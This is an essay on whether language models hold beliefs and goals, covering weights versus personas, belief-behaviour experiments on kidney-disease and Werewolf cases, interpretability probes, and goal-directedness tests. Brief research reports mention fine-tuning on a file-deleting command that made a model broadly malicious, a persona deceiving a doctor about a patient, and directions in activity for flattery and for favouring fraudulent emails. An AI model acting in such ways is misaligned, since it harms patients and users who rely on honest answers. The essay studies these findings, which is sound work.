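Suppose a doctor types the details of a seventy-year-old man into a chatbot and asks how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The chatbot answers that the chance is 70 per cent and that the man should have a test. The doctor tells a colleague, "This language model believes the patient is ill."

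She could check this in some of the ways Ann's friends might check Ann's beliefs. She could see whether the model's other answers and choices fit, find out what goes on inside it, or investigate what connects its words with illness. But first she has to decide what "this language model" refers to, which is hardly ever a problem with Ann.

### Weights, conversation or persona

A model's weights are the numbers that its makers adjust during training and then leave fixed while people use it. Many people use the same weights at once, so the weights may give one hospital the answer that a man is ill while giving another, which entered different test results, the answer that he is healthy. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for the thing that has the beliefs.

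The weights are a poor candidate for having a belief about this man, because they don't change when the doctor types in his details and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. At most they might have general beliefs, such as that kidney disease is more common in old age. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may send successive steps of one conversation to computers in New York, Texas and California, and each computer may be working on many other conversations.

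Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour what they call a virtual instance over at least these two candidates. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also thinks that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, but he allows one such entity to survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin do not, and they use an experiment on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to explain why. Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" inside Claude before it had produced the first word of the second line, and later steps drew on this activity. If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received the text so far but not the activity. It would have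 had to process the text again with different weights, and might have ended the line with "habit".

If a company switched models during the doctor's conversation, the new one might produce a much lower figure than 70 per cent. Chalmers's view implies that a single speaker would have changed its mind without any new evidence, while Beckmann and Butlin's implies that a second mind would have replaced the first and disagreed with it. The second description seems better, though Beckmann and Butlin admit that something similar could conceivably happen to one person through brain surgery.

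When a conversation moves to another computer running the same model, the new computer usually rebuilds the internal activity from the transcript, and the result is almost identical. Such near-duplicates of a conversation are routine, whereas philosophers have to imagine duplicates of Ann. Someone who thinks a system's beliefs are fixed by what is inside it should say that the model believes the man is ill in both runs. The activity would also be almost the same if the doctor had typed the whole transcript herself, including the chatbot's half. We could not then say that the model remembered recommending a test, since it never recommended one, just as Swampman cannot remember Davidson's house.

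The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also uses stored results from all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step after the first hundred words or word-parts can draw on 64,000 separate links to them. The number alone doesn't show that the links are psychological, since a spreadsheet could have as many. The rhyme is better evidence, because the stored activity there seems to work rather like an intention.

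A model can take on different characters, even within one conversation. Companies train models to behave as a helpful assistant, but a prompt or a little further training can bring out a different character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it became malicious in general, even naming Hitler as someone it would invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin call a character a persona if it is stable, recognisable on different occasions, and has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

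Two personas with the same weights may differ in what they take to be true, and not just in what they tell people. Beckmann and Butlin report a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues of a pattern of internal activity that marks whether a model represents a claim as true or false. The study found that this marking depends on the persona. So if a malicious persona tells the doctor that the man is healthy in order to keep him from being treated, it may not be lying, because the model may no longer believe that he is ill.

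Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways the persona could be the believer, either as it appears in one conversation or as it appears in every conversation with that model. For a belief about one patient, the second option has the same problem as treating the weights as the believer, because the assistant in most other conversations has no information about him. The doctor's claim is most plausible if she means the model as it runs in her conversation, in its role as assistant.

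### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist would ask whether the model's answers and choices fit together. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach in their 2025 guide to what ChatGPT wants. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder test how well we can predict models' behavior by attributing beliefs to them, without committing themselves to interpretationism.

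Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from an American health survey, and the models judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who secretly belongs to the hostile werewolf team, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, they read about a social-science experiment and judged whether one of its two conditions would produce a higher average result than the other.

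Each model answered sixteen separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as that the patient was ill. The model had to give a number, choose from a scale running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and pick one of five ranges. The other thirteen prompts asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and twelve set conditions like these:

- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent.
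- Decide whether to screen, if missing an ill patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not.

Anyone who maximises expected value should make the same decision in response to all three of these prompts. If *p* is the chance that the patient is ill, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is more than a fifth. Smolin and Wilder used each kind of prompt with four thresholds, from 5 to 33.3 per cent.

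They then tried to explain all sixteen responses about a patient by one number, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. Without some limit on how *z* relates to the responses, a single number could encode any behaviour at all. They took two conditions from Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which apply to any agent that roughly maximises expected utility. Its degree of belief must include all the information about the patient's illness that affects its choices, and a higher degree of belief must not make it less likely to screen. Smolin and Wilder's formula for each decision amounts to this:

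odds of screening = (odds of illness according to *z* / odds of illness at the threshold)ᵝ

At the threshold, the model is as likely to screen as not. The exponent *β* determines how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent, and *z* is 10 per cent for one patient and 50 per cent for another. If *β* is 1, the model will screen the first patient about 31 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. If *β* is 5, the figures are about 2 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

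Choices alone would not determine the scale of *z*, just as Ann's bets on the hamper did not. Smolin and Wilder set the scale using the numerical probabilities that the model outputs.

They fitted the formulas to some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. When a highly capable model responded differently to two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in such a model's responses. The less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions followed *z* only loosely. Using two numbers for each case instead of one made no detectable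 difference, and neither did using more flexible formulas.

Smolin and Wilder also predicted kinds of decision that they had not used to fit the formulas. For instance, they could fit the formulas to the thresholds and costs and then predict the bets, or fit them to Werewolf and the experiments and then predict the screening of patients. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for the weaker ones. This is probably the most impressive result in the paper, because supposing that a system has beliefs helped to predict decisions of a new kind. Someone can often predict more decisions of the same kind from the system's record without that supposition.

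They also checked whether *z* left anything out. If a model gave two groups of patients the same *z*, and the group it chose to screen contained more people who were actually ill, its choices would depend on information missing from *z*. The most capable models showed very little sign of this.

### When confidence and choices don't match

Smolin and Wilder compare the threshold in each prompt with the one the model seems to use. In the strongest models the two were close, and it made little difference whether the prompt set a threshold, gave costs or offered a bet. Weaker models were more affected by the wording. Many of them needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction to screen.

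Suppose a weak model puts a patient's chance of being ill at 40 per cent but declines a bet that gains two points if he is ill and loses one if he isn't. The bet is worth 0.2 points on average, so the model's choice contradicts its stated probability. The model may still have a real opinion about the patient. If it regularly accepts such bets when its stated probability is above 50 per cent and declines them when it is lower, an observer can predict its choices from that probability. A person who dislikes risk might choose in the same way, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such choices are irrational.

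Smolin and Wilder's results help explain earlier findings that seem to count against attributing beliefs to models. They cite Arka Pal and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models' stated confidence does not match their actions, and others who found that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people are inconsistent in the same ways. A mismatch is a good reason not to take a model's stated number at face value, but it doesn't rule out a single degree of belief that influences both the number and the action, because that belief may affect them differently. This defence is less convincing for the weakest models, because their responses were also hard to predict from any single number, so the evidence that they have a belief is weak.

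The doctor could learn most of what she wants to know by asking a highly capable model once, but she would learn much less from a weaker one. For the best models, the stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses combined.

However, she might get a different number if she asked again. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and what they write is partly random. Smolin and Wilder studied this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using thirty cases from each domain. They had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. They could usually predict a model's decisions better from answers that followed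 the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning still helped somewhat.

So the model can reach different degrees of belief in two conversations that begin with the same patient and the same weights. This supports attributing the belief to the conversation, though the weights and the patient's details clearly influence it a lot. In the main experiment, the sixteen prompts about each patient were separate short conversations, so the *z* behind them is something they had in common. It need not be exactly what the model "believed" in any one of them.

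### What the choices leave open

The experiments covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. A doctor who believes that a patient is ill will also run tests in a sensible order, change her mind when the results come back, and explain herself to the patient's family. Smolin and Wilder say that others should study tasks that involve more than one decision. Twelve of the thirteen decision prompts also told the model what threshold to use or what was at stake, so the experiments mainly test belief when the goals are known.

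Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle what belief is, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a calculator for a patient's risk of kidney disease could have sixteen buttons, one for each prompt, that each apply a simple rule to the same number. It would do better than any of the nine models, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. An interpretationist can answer that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a calculator to predict it, or that it has only an extremely simple belief. A language model has a better claim to beliefs because it also handles Werewolf and social science and can discuss the patient's diet, not because of the single number *z*.

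Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, their argument is that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever rely on the ordinary use of words such as "answer" and "suggest", and on the connection between those words and belief, rather than starting with a theory of belief and checking whether models satisfy it.

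A critic could object that this use of "answer" is too loose to support the conclusion, since Chisholm's cash register also "answers" when someone asks it for the sum of 7 and 5. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, makes the point by looking at people's reasons. They ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may be able to tell them, and they have reasons for answering too. If answering in the full sense requires such reasons, Cappelen and Dever are right that only something with beliefs and desires can do it, but they still need to show that models answer in this sense. If answering doesn't require such reasons, models certainly answer questions, but it doesn't follow that they have beliefs.

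### Looking for the belief inside

Someone who agrees with Fodor that a belief is an inner representation with a certain role will want to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An inner state should carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a selection process. They argue that language models meet all five to a significant degree.

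Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included no board or rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program, to predict what is on each of the sixty-four squares from the model's internal activity alone. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

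However, a probe can be misleading. The model may have stored only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned enough about Othello to work out the board for itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity that seemed to represent a certain square, and the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using the representation, which a successful probe alone would not show.

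Testing the doctor's claim would take the same two steps. Researchers would need to find activity in the model that reliably shows whether it treats this patient as ill, then alter that activity to see whether the model stops recommending a test. Smolin and Wilder did neither, since they studied only the models' responses. Their results could still help by showing what behaviour the inner state should explain.

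Even if researchers found the right activity, it might represent the man as ill without being a belief that he is. The prompt "Suppose the patient were ill" would presumably also make the model represent a patient as ill. Goldstein and Levinstein consider requiring that a model with beliefs also mark some claims as true and others as false, and use these marks to determine its output. Some researchers think they have found such marks, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have criticised their evidence. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, any such marks would belong to a persona and not simply to the weights.

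Researchers also disagree about how orderly the representations are. Some have concluded that Othello-GPT produces its moves using thousands of separate rules, each covering one kind of situation. Some models that had learned "A is B" also failed to answer questions that required "B is A". A person who believes that the new doctor is Ben's sister can usually tell you who Ben's sister is. If a model can't do the equivalent, its inner state doesn't have the full causal role of the belief. Having that role is a matter of degree, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of their conditions to a small extent.

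They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. They are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act, and without these the representations would not be beliefs. They also think the question will be easier to settle on Fodor's kind of view than on interpretationism, because researchers can inspect every part of a model's activity. They seem right about access to the evidence, but researchers still have to agree on which role in producing behaviour makes a representation a belief.

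### Whether the model's words are about the patient

The model has never seen a patient, and on a simple causal theory its states could represent illness only if illness caused them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is a causal chain, since illness caused people to write about it and the model learned from what they wrote. They also mention a barometer, which represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, because falling air pressure causes both. For this patient the chain is quite short, because someone examined him and recorded the results that the doctor typed in.

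Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens to two islanders through an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of them, without ever seeing anything on the islands. When one islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus can't help her with it, because it has learned only patterns of words. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus represents. They say it might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many newer models take in pictures as well as text, so the objection would not apply to them in the same way.

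A causal chain can also settle which of two things a word is about, as it does for Oscar and his twin on Putnam's account. But philosophers disagree about whether a model is part of the right kind of chain. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to whatever the people who wrote its training text were referring to, because the model continues a chain of communication that began with them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disagrees, arguing that models' names are not connected to human chains of communication. It still allows that the output can be meaningful and true in a derivative way, which its subtitle links to the intentions behind the model's design.

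Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. One reply is that a model can defer to human speakers, much as Putnam relied on experts to distinguish elms from beeches, but they think their argument survives it. Their second premise depends on what an intention is, and an interpretationist would reject it if attributing intentions to a model predicted its behaviour well enough. Their conclusion depends on models lacking the relevant intentions, so we can't use it as independent evidence that models have no beliefs or desires.

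Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding content. Even a new sentence may get its meaning from the human text it is based on. The idea is harder to defend when a model seems to use a new name for a new thing. Suppose a model detects a pattern in a hospital's records that nobody has described and calls it "Harrow's sign". No one has used the name before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from human text.

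If the model had beliefs and intentions, it could have introduced the name as a doctor would. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can offer this solution, because on their view a model has such attitudes if they explain its behaviour well. The model wouldn't need to be conscious or intelligent, and even very simple creatures might have such attitudes. But the solution depends on interpretationism, and someone who rejects that view might say instead that the name begins to refer to the pattern when the doctors reading the output start to use it.

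Whether a model's words have meaning is a different question from whether it has beliefs. A medical textbook contains true sentences about kidney disease but has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein mention someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. She has many beliefs, even if the words mean nothing when she says them. The doctor's claim is about an inner state of the model or a pattern in its behaviour, and the meaning of the words "70 per cent" is at best evidence for it.

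### Whether a model has goals

A system can carry out a task without caring about it, so the model may not want to help the doctor who asks it for a diagnosis, even if it seems to. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this difficulty about AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web browsers to complete long tasks. A coding agent may break a job into parts, write and test a program, and try again when its plan fails. We naturally explain this behaviour by a goal, but the user's prompt supplies that goal, and many agents keep no memory of it once the session ends.

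It can still make sense to ask how persistently a model pursues a goal someone has given it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required them to gather information, think hard and carry out plans. A model may fail such a task because it lacks the necessary skills, however firmly it pursues the goal, so the researchers used smaller tasks to estimate each model's skills and then checked whether it used them fully in the larger task.

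Suppose a model can read any patient's record correctly and always pick out the more seriously ill of two patients. It is then asked to find the most seriously ill of ten. If it reads only three records and names one of those patients, a lack of skill can't explain the failure, so the model has not done all it could to achieve the goal.

The researchers found that most models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's level of goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, was distinct from its task performance, and changed only moderately when the prompt encouraged or discouraged it. The consistency is some reason to think the researchers measured a real disposition. But it is a disposition to pursue whatever goal the prompt sets, as a conscientious employee might, rather than a desire for any particular result. The tests date from April 2025, and newer agents may well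 do better.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of a language model that has to find its way across a grid to a goal. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. The model's success depended on the grid's difficulty, but not much on changes that left the difficulty the same, and it could also deal with more than one goal.

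The researchers then used probes to look for a map in the model's activity. They found one that showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with it. When the model reasoned before moving, its activity changed to represent less about the layout and more about the next move. The map is better evidence of a goal than the moves alone, because it shows that the model represents the place it is heading for. It also helps explain the agent's mistakes. If the agent walks past the goal but its map puts the goal one square further on, it is probably wrong about where the goal is rather than no longer pursuing it. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell which explanation was right.

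A goal in a grid task lasts only for that task, and it is less clear that models have longer-lasting goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each conversation may contain a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Another is that all the agents may have the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different people different things to achieve it.

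The first reply fits the earlier conclusion about beliefs, but it makes a model's goals short-lived. The second would give the model a lasting goal, but it risks explaining everything, because almost any answer might be an attempt to please somebody. The suggestion that Ann only ever wants to do what she is doing has the same problem. To test the second reply, researchers would need some sign of the goal other than the answers it is supposed to explain. Beckmann and Butlin describe one possible source of such evidence. Researchers have found a direction in some models' internal activity that corresponds to flattering the user, and they can make a model flatter users more or less by adjusting its activity along that direction.

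Beckmann and Butlin also report a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model favours a given task. In the usual assistant persona, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a fraudulent email, but in a malicious persona it was high for the fraudulent email. If this activity helps to determine which tasks a model takes on, it is a reasonable candidate for something like a desire, but any description of what the model desires would have to specify the persona.
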